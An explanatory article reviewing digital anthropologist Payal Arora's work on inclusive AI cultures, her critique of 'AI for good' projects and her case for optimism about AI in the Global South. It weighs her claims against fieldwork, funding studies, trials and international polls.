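# Payal Arora on Inclusive AI Cultures and the Problem with "AI for Good"

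## Payal Arora's work and the Utrecht chair

Payal Arora is a digital anthropologist who has held the Chair in Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University, in the Netherlands, since January 2024. She studies how people outside the West, many of them young and poor, use digital technology, and she argues that the companies and aid agencies that build for them tend to misjudge what these users want. In recent years she has applied that argument to artificial intelligence. She says AI systems rest on Western data and assumptions, and that projects promoted as "AI for good" repeat the mistakes of colonial rule and development aid. She is also optimistic about technology, which is less common among critics of the AI industry.

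Anthropologists usually spend long periods among the people they study, watching what they do and talking with them, and write up the results as an ethnography. Digital anthropology applies that method to computers, phones and life online. In *When it comes to digital culture*, Utrecht University's notice of Arora's appointment, she describes it as looking at media cultures from the bottom up, from the user's side.

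The "Global South" means Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. Arora uses the term politically, for countries that share a colonial history and have less power over technology. She also calls these countries the "Majority World". According to the university, about 90 percent of the world's young people live outside the West. "WEIRD" stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. It describes the societies that supply most AI training data and most of the users designers have in mind.

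"Next billion users" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It began as industry language for people about to come online. In Google's *The next billion users are the future of the internet*, they live in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and a Google executive in GovTech Singapore's *What the next billion internet users want* describes many of them as middle class, with smartphones and data plans. Arora uses the term for mostly young, low-income people who got online through cheap phones and data, so findings about one group may not hold for the other.

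### Movie vans and cybercafés

Her doubts about development projects go back to one she worked on. In the early 2000s she joined a team bringing the internet to a poor rural area of southern India. This was probably the Hewlett-Packard scheme in the town of Kuppam that she mentions elsewhere. The team put up kiosks, something like cash machines for information, where women were meant to look up health advice, farmers to check crop prices and children to practise English. Vans carried the technology to outlying villages and showed films to draw a crowd. Arora told the podcaster Roman Mars, in an episode that Google paid for, that villagers soon knew the vehicles as movie vans and treated the internet demonstration as a toilet break. Children used the kiosks to play games.

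The story supports two explanations: people wanted fun more than information, or the information was of little use to them because the farmers already knew they were selling below the city price but could not afford to cart unsold goods home. A designer who believes the first will build something more entertaining, while one who believes the second will focus on roads and markets. Arora makes both points, but her later work emphasizes the first more.

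Her fieldwork in Almora is much better documented. Almora is a town of about 56,000 people in the Indian Himalayas, some eight hours from Delhi. Nine in ten people in its district lived in villages, mostly as subsistence farmers. Arora spent eight months there for her doctorate at Columbia University. *Dot Com Mantra* (Arora, 2010), her book based on this work, is about how people in the town used computers in public places outside school, and what they used them for.

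She lived at a local charity for education and the environment, which brought villagers in for training every week. She spent perhaps a third of her time travelling to nearby villages and towns. She interviewed teachers, students, officials, traders and holy men, surveyed young people, and followed week-long discussions among a total of 160 farmers. She also worked for free at the most popular cybercafé to see what went on inside. She admits that this made her complicit in some schoolwork that a teacher might call plagiarism.

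People in Almora first directed Arora to two failing schemes that few people used. These were government computer centres meant to spread useful knowledge to villagers, and the Hole in the Wall project, whose outdoor kiosks were supposed to let children teach themselves without a school. Meanwhile, the number of cybercafés had grown from four to twenty in the almost two years since broadband arrived, and their owners credited Orkut, a social network. One owner, a retired soldier, told her that without Orkut his computers would hardly get used. Young couples with nowhere else to meet sat in separate curtained booths and flirted by chat, with friends posted at a safe distance.

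To find out whether such leisure was a habit of the better-off, Arora interviewed almost 100 students at three colleges. At a private college in town, 77 percent of the students had a computer at home, compared with 28 percent at a government college in town, where "home" mostly meant a hostel. At a government college in a village, nobody had one, and students got about five minutes a week on a school machine. Yet students at all three colleges described computers as portals of entertainment, good for songs, films and photographs, and most hoped for a career in computing. On this evidence, money affected students' access to computers much more than it affected what they wanted from them.

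This finding is real but narrow. Most of the cybercafé users came from the town, as Arora notes, and the village students who called computers fun had barely used one, so their answers probably reflect their hopes more than their habits. None of the three colleges gave students internet access. They offered an encyclopedia on CD, and one principal defended the ban on the grounds that students would only chat and download music. Students were therefore bound to use cybercafés for whatever the colleges kept out. But they also did a good deal of homework there, to which Arora devotes a chapter. She also acknowledges that her study was limited by living at the charity, which affected what people told her, and by her choice to cover several sites instead of studying one in depth.

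### From one town to the next billion

*The Next Billion Users* (Harvard University Press, 2019) extends the argument to much of the world. Arora says that the global poor go online largely for play, romance and company, much as richer people do, and are far from "virtuous utilitarians" who go online mainly to study, look for work and read about health. Her examples include Himalayan teenagers who share one computer, passwords and profiles, Chinese gaming factories where work and leisure mix, and young women in Riyadh who put on a fashion show on YouTube.

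Arora calls what planners miss the "leisure divide". Development agencies had long talked about digital divides in access to devices and connections, and in skills such as literacy. Arora adds a third divide in motives, meaning what poor people want from digital life and why it matters to them. *A new view of the fortune at the bottom*, in strategy+business, recounts how she extends the point to piracy. Where a DVD can cost a week's wages and there is no cinema, people copy films, and she suggests that media companies should change their business models before they tighten enforcement.

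Arora's evidence comes from case studies and her own visits to factory towns, slums, townships and favelas, and covers India, China, South Africa, Brazil and parts of the Middle East. In a review headed *The Next Billion Users*, Narayanamoorthy (2019) finds the arguments "compelling in their banality" because they come down to the poor being like everyone else. A few well-observed cases are enough to overturn a stereotype. But ethnography can't show how much of their time online low-income users spend on play, or whether the share differs from that in Rotterdam, so "largely" is Arora's judgement.

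Arora herself says that men dominate the places where poor people enjoy themselves online. Narayanamoorthy suggests that the internet may serve a different and more liberating purpose for women, a question the book raises only briefly. strategy+business objected instead that Arora criticized the usual ways of building for the poor without offering alternatives. In much of her work since then, especially at Utrecht, she has tried to offer some.

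### The chair and the Inclusive AI Lab

Arora came to Utrecht from Erasmus University Rotterdam, where she had taught since 2009 and had held a chair in technology, values and global media cultures since 2019. Her new post is in the Department of Media and Culture Studies, among humanities scholars rather than computer scientists. In the appointment notice, she complains that technology companies see the Global South as copycat nations and that aid agencies see its people mainly as beneficiaries. She thinks neither expects to learn anything there. She wants them to treat young people in these countries as inventors and makers as well as sources of data.

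At Utrecht she founded the Inclusive AI Lab, which the university also calls the Inclusive AI Group. Its stated mission is to help build AI data, tools and services around the needs of users whom the industry has long neglected, chiefly in the Global South. Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI* sets out five research clusters:

- Sustainable AI connects responsible innovation with local businesses and their environmental practices.
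- Creative AI works on the datasets and tools behind AI-made images and other creative work, so that artists and traditions from the Global South have a larger place in them.
- Cross-Cultural AI Ethics looks for perspectives missing from debates about AI and brings people with different values into conversation about design.
- Feminist AI develops systems that take account of gender, starting from the experience of workers and activists.
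- Responsible AI teaches data literacy and designs models together with users, with the aim that a model should fit one place and still be able to spread to others.

The lab bases its approach to data on the CARE principles for governing Indigenous data. It is also a consortium with industry. Utrecht University names Laura Herman, head of AI research at Adobe, as the lab's co-leader, and lists among its collaborators the Institute of Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, AlgorithmWatch, General Electric, KPMG, IDEO and the British Council. Adobe and Google have both funded Arora's research. Jaarbeurs' *Interview Payal Arora* describes the lab as led by women and by the Global South. That may fairly describe the people who run its projects, but the host university is Dutch and most of the named partners are Western organisations.

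"AI cultures" is a loose term, most easily understood by comparison with the more familiar "AI bias". A system is biased when its results are skewed against some group, as when a hiring tool ranks equally qualified women lower. Researchers can measure the skew against a standard and try to remove it, often with better data. Utrecht also has a chair for this kind of work. CWI's *Laura Hollink appointed as Professor Responsible AI in Culture and Media* describes a post, begun in March 2026, that centres on uncovering bias in systems such as recommendation algorithms. Studying AI cultures means asking where the standard comes from, what people in a given place use the tool for, whose idea of a good picture or a sensible answer it follows, and who gets the credit when it draws on those people's work.

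A scene from the Almora cybercafé, well before generative AI, shows the difference. Two girls were searching Google for "Western painting" for a school art portfolio. They clicked past 361 images before reaching the Mona Lisa, including paintings of horses by a Chinese artist who had studied in Paris and Berlin. A bias audit could count the images from each country. Arora was more interested in how the girls used ideas from home, school and the media to decide what was Western enough. She was also interested in how a good marketer could push a commercial gallery above the Louvre in the results. More varied data would not have settled either matter. The two approaches overlap in practice, and Arora's own projects include one on removing bias from data for creative AI and another on discrimination in automated hiring.

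### *From Pessimism to Promise* and its audiences

MIT Press published Arora's most recent book, *From Pessimism to Promise*, in September 2024. After correcting a false picture of poor users in her earlier work, she recommends them as guides in this book. She draws on fieldwork in places such as Brazil, India and Bangladesh to explain why young people there are so hopeful about technology while Western headlines are so bleak. She calls the Western mood "pessimism paralysis", a despair that stops people from trying to improve anything.

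Penguin Random House lists five chapters in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024): "AI for Good, Bad, and the Ugly", "Algorithms of Aspiration", "Digital Desire", "Surveillance of Care" and "Green Design". Arora writes about design that starts from relationships between people, about online spaces for sex, pleasure and care, and about what designers could learn from women's collectives. She also contrasts Indigenous environmental practices with some ideas popular with Western environmentalists, including degrowth, the proposal that rich economies should deliberately produce and consume less. Throughout, she treats hope as a duty for designers and not just a mood she found in her fieldwork.

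She makes this case to people who commission and build technology at least as much as to other scholars. Arora lists consulting for Adobe and the design firm IDEO, and seats on the advisory committee of a United Nations unit for digital government (until 2030) and the executive committee of NETmundial+10, a meeting on internet governance. Her argument about leisure has also reached humanitarian agencies. Her CV (Arora, 2023) lists a $50,000 grant from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, to study digital leisure among displaced people in Brazil. In September 2026 she gave a keynote for ICTU, the Dutch government's IT body.

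This audience includes universities in the Global South. In October 2026 Arora visited the University of Cape Town, where she held a roundtable with postgraduate students, a staff seminar in film and media studies and a workshop with the centre for teaching innovation. Her host was Tanja Bosch, who founded the Digital Media Sociology Lab there in 2025. In allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), Bosch says her lab aims to get past both hype and pessimism and ask how people "actually live with, adapt and reshape" new technologies.

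Three claims recur in Arora's work on AI, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is that "AI for good", the promise of AI as a remedy for poverty, disease or poor schooling, is a bad way to frame what people in the Global South need. The record of such projects is relevant evidence for judging this claim. The second is that optimism there is rational, given the alternatives people have. Surveys showing a lot of hope cannot establish this by themselves, since hopeful people can be wrong. The third is that designers get better results when they work with users than when they work on their behalf, which needs to be tested by comparing the two approaches.

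## The case against "AI for good" projects

Arora's objection to "AI for good" begins with who decides what is good. Her example in an opinion piece, *AI isn't going to save us* (Arora, 2021), is anti-poaching software. Intel's TrailGuard system photographs suspected poachers and alerts park rangers, and Microsoft, Google and Alibaba back similar conservation projects. She accused the industry of repeating a history of "self-defined goodness", in which companies decide for themselves that their tools do good. This is a hard case for her because hardly anyone opposes saving elephants, so any dispute has to be about whom the cameras photograph and who is responsible for mistakes.

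Arora sets out her argument in *How ‘AI for Good’ is Bad for Product Design* (Arora, 2024), an extract from *From Pessimism to Promise* published on the technology website Built In. Colonial governments, she writes, also claimed to be doing good, and their "good subject" was someone who submitted to the existing order. Technology companies now want the next billion users as customers and describe the effort as altruism. The institutions that deal with these users, she argues, have fixed ideas about them. Aid agencies imagine the "virtuous poor", who go online for useful purposes and leap out of poverty with a new device. Businesses imagine natural entrepreneurs who improvise their way out of poverty. Education policymakers imagine children who can teach themselves with the right software. These assumptions skew the data, which then seem to confirm them, and the resulting products fail and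 join what Arora calls a "graveyard of apps".

Arora says least about how a picture of users gets into the data, but one of her older articles helps explain it. *The leisure divide* (Arora, 2012) begins with the billions that agencies have spent on internet access and their need to show economic results. Researchers therefore study closely how Indian farmers look up crop prices, and dismiss the same farmers' time on Orkut as anecdote. Data gathered this way will be full of farmers checking prices, so the next designer will build another price service. This account is plausible, and it explains how a project could go wrong without anyone meaning harm. But it concerns research on users, and AI training data may go wrong in other ways.

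These criticisms don't make Arora an opponent of all such projects. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published another extract from the book as *Making "AI for Good" Better*, which Arora says is about what technology philanthropy needs to do. In *Reimagining AI for the Majority World*, a World Summit AI interview, she complains that "AI for good" initiatives still assume that innovation happens in the West and then spreads to everyone else.

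### Macaulay and Sachs

Two of Arora's historical examples contain errors. In one, she calls Lord Macaulay "the secretary of war in colonial India" when he wrote his Minute on education in 1835. He was then the law member of the Governor-General's council, and became Secretary at War, in London, in 1839. The error doesn't affect her argument, since Macaulay did dismiss Sanskrit and Arabic learning and did want the government to spend its education money on English. But Arora leaves out that he also argued from demand. He wrote that the government had to pay students to learn Arabic and Sanskrit, while those who wanted to learn English were willing to pay for it. He could therefore claim to be giving users what they wanted, even though Arora presents him as the model of the colonial improver.

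Arora's other, more important error is placing the economist Jeffrey Sachs in the Latin America of the 1970s, administering "shock therapy" and "disaster capitalism". Sachs was a student for most of that decade. He began advising Bolivia in 1985, and later Poland and Russia. The famous shock treatment of the 1970s took place in Chile, where economists trained in Chicago carried it out under a military dictatorship. Naomi Klein popularised the phrase "disaster capitalism" in 2007. Bolivia, by contrast, had an elected government and inflation of thousands of percent a year. The programme there brought inflation down quickly, and the state mining company then shed most of its workers. People still argue about whether it was worth the harm, so it is a poor example of a remedy that simply failed.

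The corrected history gives good reason to distrust powerful people who say they are doing good, but it can't show whether a particular AI project works.

### The computer in the wall

Arora has studied the self-taught child more closely than the other stereotypes. In 1999 the Indian software and training company NIIT set a computer into the wall between its New Delhi office and a slum, and put a video camera in a tree to record what happened. Within eight months, children with little schooling had worked out without lessons how to open programs, browse the web and download games and music. Sugata Mitra, who led the experiment, called this "minimally invasive education", and the Hole-in-the-Wall scheme later put kiosks in playgrounds elsewhere in India and abroad. In *The “Hole in the wall” experiments* (Mitra, 2007), he reported that children who used them seemed to score higher in English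 and mathematics, and could pass a government computer exam on their own.

*Hope in the Wall?* (Arora, 2010) is about two kiosks that failed. Both opened in October 2002 in the grounds of government schools, and Arora came across their remains during her fieldwork in Almora. Vandals destroyed the kiosk in the town within months. A teacher told her that the scheme had left the keys with a school watchman but did not pay him for the extra work. Electricity bills kept arriving for months after the kiosk stopped working.

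The second kiosk, in the nearby village of Hawalbagh, lasted until 2007. Teachers there remembered a few boys playing games, but the caretaker recalled four or five years of steady use by students whose colleges had no computers, with a full-time instructor to help them. Then nobody paid the electricity bill, and the authorities cut off the power. Keeping the kiosk going would have cost 300 rupees a month, about eight US dollars. The organisation had planned to support it for three years and expected the village head to take over after that.

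Arora thinks the schools' indifference to the kiosks followed from the theory behind them, because teachers who hear that their teaching is "invasive" have little reason to look after the computer that is supposed to replace it. She also doubts that children left to themselves share fairly. At the Hewlett-Packard kiosks where she had worked earlier, the same groups of boys took over and played games. She counts this against the kiosks, which fits poorly with her later defence of play.

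The caretaker's account suggests a more mundane explanation, that the Hawalbagh kiosk worked until a small bill went unpaid. An instructor was also on hand, so the kiosk was never a clean test of children learning alone.

Mitra replied in *Afterthoughts* (Mitra and Arora, 2010). He agreed that the abandoned kiosk was not an isolated case and said that his own book recorded others. He pointed out that the vandalism had happened in Almora, the richer place, not in Hawalbagh (Arora's article is inconsistent about which). He denied that the scheme aimed to be independent of schools, since it sold its products to them. He said its purpose was to reach children in places that have no good schools and that good teachers avoid. This is a serious reply, because a kiosk should be compared with whatever else those children had. It fits these two kiosks less well, since both stood in the grounds of a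 working school.

By then Mitra had a new result from the village of Kalikuppam. Children there had studied at a kiosk with the help of a volunteer mediator, and he claimed that they matched pupils at a high-performing private school. Arora asked whether the private pupils had spent as long on the material as the village children, who had 75 days, and what else they had learned in that time. Without those details, and with the village children still going to school, it is hard to say how much the kiosk added.

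There was also little independent research to settle the matter. Dangwal and Kapur (2008), in *Children's learning processes using unsupervised "hole in the wall" computers*, studied 250 children aged 8 to 14, but they worked for NIIT and relied on qualitative and anecdotal evidence. In *Mitra hole in wall but holes in research*, the education blogger Donald Clark (2020) still found little independent work on the scheme. Arora had no test scores either. Her evidence of ruins and people's recollections was enough to show that two kiosks had fallen out of use, but not what anyone had learned on them.

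### A bar of soap

Arora's evidence for the claim about data comes from photographs of household objects. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory tested six image-recognition systems. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, as they stood in February 2019, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. The researchers used 20,455 images of 117 kinds of object from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that shows how families on different incomes live. Each system gave its five best guesses for each image, and human judges decided whether any was right.

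Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The researchers also looked at India alone, to check whether the income gap only reflected differences between countries, and accuracy there still tended to rise with income. The systems labelled soap in a home in Nepal as cheese, bread and "comfort food". Most of the commercial services also missed the soap in a British home, labelling the sink, the tap or the bathroom around it, and only IBM's returned "soap dispenser".

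DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. The big public image collections held few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The makers of these collections had also searched the web for images in English, and a search for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi brings up different pictures.

Arora reports the country gap almost correctly, but she describes the African homes as low-income, whereas the study compared whole countries. The finding supports her point about WEIRD users, since it shows that the default home in the data was Western and fairly well off. It is not evidence about the virtuous poor, the natural entrepreneurs or the self-taught children. The skew came from English search terms and from where the photographs were taken, so researchers could reduce it with better data without changing their attitudes to the poor. The systems were also ordinary commercial products,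 not "AI for good" projects.

Part of the gap may come from how the systems were tested. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by their use, so pots for keeping food cool count as refrigerators, and all the judges lived in the United States. A Western default can also get into the labels used for scoring. A later study, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), matches Dollar Street's labels to those of ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing such systems. "Soap for hands and body" becomes "soap dispenser", and "everyday shoes" becomes "running shoe", so a model must label a bar of soap a dispenser to be marked correct. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) tries to separate the possible causes. For about 14,000 of the photographs, annotators recorded how each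 differed from typical examples in features such as pose, size and style.

The 2019 figures are out of date. Current models are trained on far more images and can give free-form answers, so the size of any remaining gap needs to be measured again.

### Evidence and money

Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability and formerly sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, has a simpler complaint than Arora's. In AI Now Institute's interview *AI for Good*, she asks whether there is any empirical evidence for the promised benefits and, if so, how sound it is. She says many of the claims come from companies with an interest in selling AI, and that governments make policy and spend money based on promises. According to the summary of her case in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she wants the money to go to smaller community projects that make no grand claims.

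A well-run trial with a good result would largely answer Birhane. It would not fully answer Arora, who could still ask who chose what the trial measured. Birhane also expects "AI for good" stories to leave people at the margins worse off. She calls this her intuition, and it needs evidence as much as the companies' promises do.

In *AI for Good shouldn't become new innovation arbitrage* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury warns that "AI for good" projects can use poorly resourced communities as testing grounds for unproven technology. *The AI for Good Agenda* (Tech Policy Press), which draws on Latin America and India, criticizes these projects for often reducing social problems to predictions about what individuals will do.

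Funders shape a project before it has users. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about $410 million in all. Most came from US organisations. Google's AI Impact Challenge, for example, asked for impact, feasibility, scalability and "use of AI", so a team with a better solution that didn't use AI had no reason to apply. A UNICEF fund wanted for-profit start-ups with a working prototype and did not ask them to consult the communities concerned. Funders that expected applicants to involve local people mostly wanted comments late on, when the project's purpose was already fixed.

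Their median grant lasted 18 months, and few grants included money to run a system afterwards. One climate programme, funded by Canadian and Swedish development agencies, told teams to find that money themselves. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with the Hawalbagh electricity bill. Funders routinely offered technical training and computing power, sometimes on their own cloud service, but none of the 35 documents mentioned training in how to work with a community.

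Some funders did better. Wellcome, a British health foundation, got fewer South African applications than it expected for a mental health data prize. For its next African round it brought in the African Population and Health Research Center, which led the selection and helped choose the themes. Applicants then got a longer timetable and a review of research on mental health in Africa.

Lin and colleagues studied what funders wrote in English, not what their projects achieved, and they say that their sample is not representative. Their study still supports the first step of Arora's argument better than her account of colonial history does, because it shows funders deciding what counts as good, and often that AI will provide it, before anyone has asked the users.

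### What defenders can point to

Supporters of these projects can cite many examples. UN News' *In the hands of innovators from the Global South* (2026) reports that several UN bodies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization, held events at India's AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 to show how they use AI for social good. The World Economic Forum's *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* (2026) describes Indian tools that turn doctors' and nurses' speech into medical records across languages, and a service for making payments by voice. People who can't type easily or read English may well find these useful, but descriptions of the tools don't measure their effects on people.

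A stronger example comes from Kenya. In 2025 Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported on an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The share of patients who said they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the study measured a benefit in a working service. The example also fits part of Arora's case, because Penda helped build the tool around its clinics' routines.

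Projects can also recover from a bad start. CAD4TB is software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. According to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, a first attempt to run it in Zambia failed because it depended on the cloud and the internet connection was too slow. The team fixed the problem by switching to a version that works offline, without having to rethink what "good" means.

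Joshi offers a more qualified defence in *‘AI for Good’ Partnerships Can Make AI Better*. She thinks many partnerships are too narrow because developers just offer cheaper access or pay for projects that use AI. She argues that developers would do better to recognize and reward what social organisations know.

Even sympathetic observers admit that results are scarce. The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026) welcomes the new work on Indian languages but says that there are no frameworks yet for rigorously assessing whether such tools improve outcomes per dollar of aid. Devex's *Can a new effort scale ‘AI for good’* describes "digital graveyards" full of pilots that never reached people, an image very close to Arora's.

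### Framing, funding or evaluation

Everyone here agrees that too many projects fail, but they disagree about why. If Arora is right about the framing, longer grants and better trials will mostly produce well-maintained tools that people do not want. The funding study suggests that many projects never get a fair chance because the money runs out soon after launch. Birhane's point applies either way, since without evaluation nobody can tell a bad idea from a good one that ran out of money.

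Of these explanations, funding has the most direct support, in the grant documents and in Hawalbagh, and the idea that stereotypes of the poor spoil the data has the least. But the causes are hard to separate. A funder who believes that children teach themselves will not budget for a teacher, and one who measures success by a model's accuracy won't find out whether anybody uses it.

One way to tell the explanations apart would be to take a tool that works as designed, pay for its upkeep for several years and see whether people use it and benefit from it. If they still ignored it, Arora's explanation would be the likely one. The Almora kiosk closed too soon to tell. At Hawalbagh, if the caretaker remembered correctly, students used the kiosk for years until the power went off.

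## The case for optimism about AI in the Global South, and its critics

Students at Hawalbagh used the kiosk because their colleges had no computers. Arora's case for optimism about AI starts with people in that position. She argues that they compare a tool with the help they can get, and that where that help is poor or missing, it is reasonable to be hopeful about AI, even if the tool makes mistakes and the company behind it wants their data.

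In *The privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) contrasts these users with a West suffering from pessimism paralysis, and calls pessimism a privilege of people secure enough to live with despair. On a podcast from the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, she describes academics and policymakers who feel guilty about using Google or ChatGPT and powerless to change them. Her alternative is "rational optimism", which means admitting the risks and putting hope into improving the tools.

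### Better than nothing

Arora gives her clearest examples in a D+C interview, *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*. The Taliban have shut Afghan women out of schools and public places, but some can still study and hold a conversation with Claude or DeepSeek. More than 60 countries criminalise homosexuality, and people there who are afraid to ask family or friends can ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal, and it will tell them they are. Children who are the first in their family to go to school, and whose parents can't pay for a tutor, can get help with homework. Arora admits that AI tools make things up, but thinks using them "is better than having no support at all".

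The argument is strongest for the Afghan women, because their alternative is so bad and a European critic has nothing to offer them instead. But the Taliban control the network, and in autumn 2025 they cut off the internet across Afghanistan for about two days.

Comparing the chatbot with no help at all leaves out a danger for queer users. Typing the question, unlike keeping quiet, leaves a record on a company's server and perhaps on a shared phone. Arora says the chatbot can save lives if the company keeps users' data safe, but users can't check whether it does.

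Researchers can test the homework example, and the results so far depend on how the tool works. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used a chatbot in after-school sessions improved their English, but teachers guided the sessions and the comparison group had no extra classes. Both trials used older models. Still, the Turkish result shows that a poorly designed AI tutor can leave students worse off than having none, so AI tutors need the same scrutiny that Arora gave the Hole-in-the-Wall computers.

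Arora qualifies her optimism in the D+C interview, where she says that too few people hold too much power over AI systems and that nobody has a meaningful way to hold the companies to account. She wants children protected from predatory tools and action taken against deepfake abuse. But she has little patience with debates about whether to ban AI. She says that people turn to it because clinics and schools have let them down, and that its popularity should therefore push governments to reform those institutions.

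### What the polls find

Arora's evidence about the mood in the Global South comes mainly from two decades of fieldwork, but she also uses survey figures. *A Tech-Optimist Global South* puts optimism about AI's benefits at 83 percent in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. These are the shares of people who thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. She credits a 2023 Stanford report, but the numbers match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos.

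Newer polls show a similar divide. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Asia and Latin America are still more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries.

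A Pew Research Center survey, which also covered 37 countries, found more pessimism when it asked about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. People there are also more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026). In the United States, 71 percent expect job losses, the third-highest share, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

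Question wording affects these results, but it doesn't account for Americans' negative views of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer.

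Arora is right that richer Western countries are gloomier about AI than much of Asia and Latin America, but the polls are much weaker evidence about the poor and marginalised people in her examples. Ipsos interviews most respondents online, and its usual method notes describe its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Gallup's figure on daily life excludes anyone who hadn't heard of AI. Pew compared high-income with middle-income countries, so its comparison excludes the poorest, such as Afghanistan and Uganda.

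By contrast, an older poll that reached further down the income scale found distrust of AI highest in lower-income countries. Gallup ran this poll, the 2021 World Risk Poll, in 121 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It predates ChatGPT, so people may well have changed their minds since. Even so, the hope Ipsos finds among online Indonesians can't be assumed to extend to rural Uganda.

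The polls also raise doubts about why people are hopeful. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) counts Singapore among the most optimistic countries, along with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Singapore is richer than most of the West and has good schools and hospitals, so a lack of alternatives can't explain the optimism there. The ranking is also based on an ambiguous figure. More than 80 percent of people in these countries said AI would profoundly change their lives, but people who fear AI could give the same answer.

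Arora also pointed to age when Siebert interviewed her for *3 Questions on what a positive digital future could look like*. She contrasted an ageing Europe with the young populations of South Asia and Africa, though she added that Europeans have real reasons for concern. But youth alone doesn't make people hopeful. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports growing concern among young Americans, who fear for their jobs. Their concern fits better with another of Arora's explanations, that people worry when they have something to lose.

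Some readers have taken a simpler picture from her book. *Two sides of the digital coin*, a review by the economist Sabnavis (2025) for India's *Financial Express*, divides opinion on technology into two camps and places the suspicious one in the West. On Arora's website, the designer Don Norman writes that many people are pessimistic about the digital world "but not the youth outside of western culture". Yet Ipsos found that almost as many people were nervous about AI as were excited by it, and often the same people were both.

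### One name for many countries

Averages like these depend on which countries go into them, and some researchers think "Global South" is a bad way to group countries. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term. Interviewees complained that it lumps together countries with very different power. They also said it suggests places that lag in AI, don't know how to use the technology and exist mainly as a market for other countries' products. A South African pointed out that China supplies internet cables to Africa and still presents itself as a fellow member of the Global South. A Black Brazilian said that Black Brazilians' experience was closer to that of lower-caste Indians than to that of São Paulo's white elite.

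This objection weakens one of Arora's main replies to sceptics. Some sceptics say the Global South is hopeful only because it is behind, and will become as gloomy as the West once it catches up. Arora told the Global Development Institute that parts of it are already ahead, citing WeChat and electric vehicles in China, and India's public digital systems, which the European Union is now studying. These are good examples for China and India, but they are little evidence about Burundi. Only the label "Global South" connects her highest survey figure, which comes from China, with her most affecting stories, which come from Afghanistan.

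In an article on deepfake abuse, Arora defends the term "Global South" as "strategic essentialism", the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak's idea that members of a group can play down their differences for a while to press a shared claim. Radiya-Dixit and Christin accept that this can help people win research money or a seat at a policy meeting, but they see it as a temporary tactic. Eighteen of their 20 interviewees used the term in their own public writing, only two of them critically, and several said that Western publishers and funders expect it.

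Switching to "Majority World", Arora's other term, wouldn't help much. One South African researcher said the people who used it were mostly scholars who had moved to the Global North. Radiya-Dixit and Christin would rather people name the country or community they mean. Arora's defence works for a campaign built on what these countries share, but not for measuring optimism, because researchers need to see how the countries differ.

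### Use, benefit and fear

Arora often cites popularity as evidence. In the D+C interview, she says ChatGPT and DeepSeek have broken download records because most people lack good healthcare or education. If so, heavy use shows how bad the alternatives are, but not how much good the tools do. AI use is also common outside the hopeful countries. In 20 of the 21 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed for Google, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year.

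Better evidence comes from people's accounts of what has changed for them. Women in Bangladesh who began selling saris on Facebook Live during the pandemic told Arora that compliments from customers gave them confidence, which changed their standing at home. That is a benefit, though a study of active sellers will miss many who failed and gave up. Other cases are only about people's hopes. Lucía, a Venezuelan refugee in Brazil, wanted to make videos about her illness so that others in her position would feel less alone. Arora's account doesn't show whether the tools helped her do this.

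When Abdelsattar (2025) asked Arora about "algorithmic colonialism" in *Fear is a privilege*, she replied that the phrase oversimplifies. She said local elites helped colonial companies exploit people, and that governments and companies often work together in the same way today. She added that many Africans see their own governments as a bigger obstacle than Big Tech, which at least lays undersea cables. She also said the average African is happy Big Tech is there, but cited no poll.

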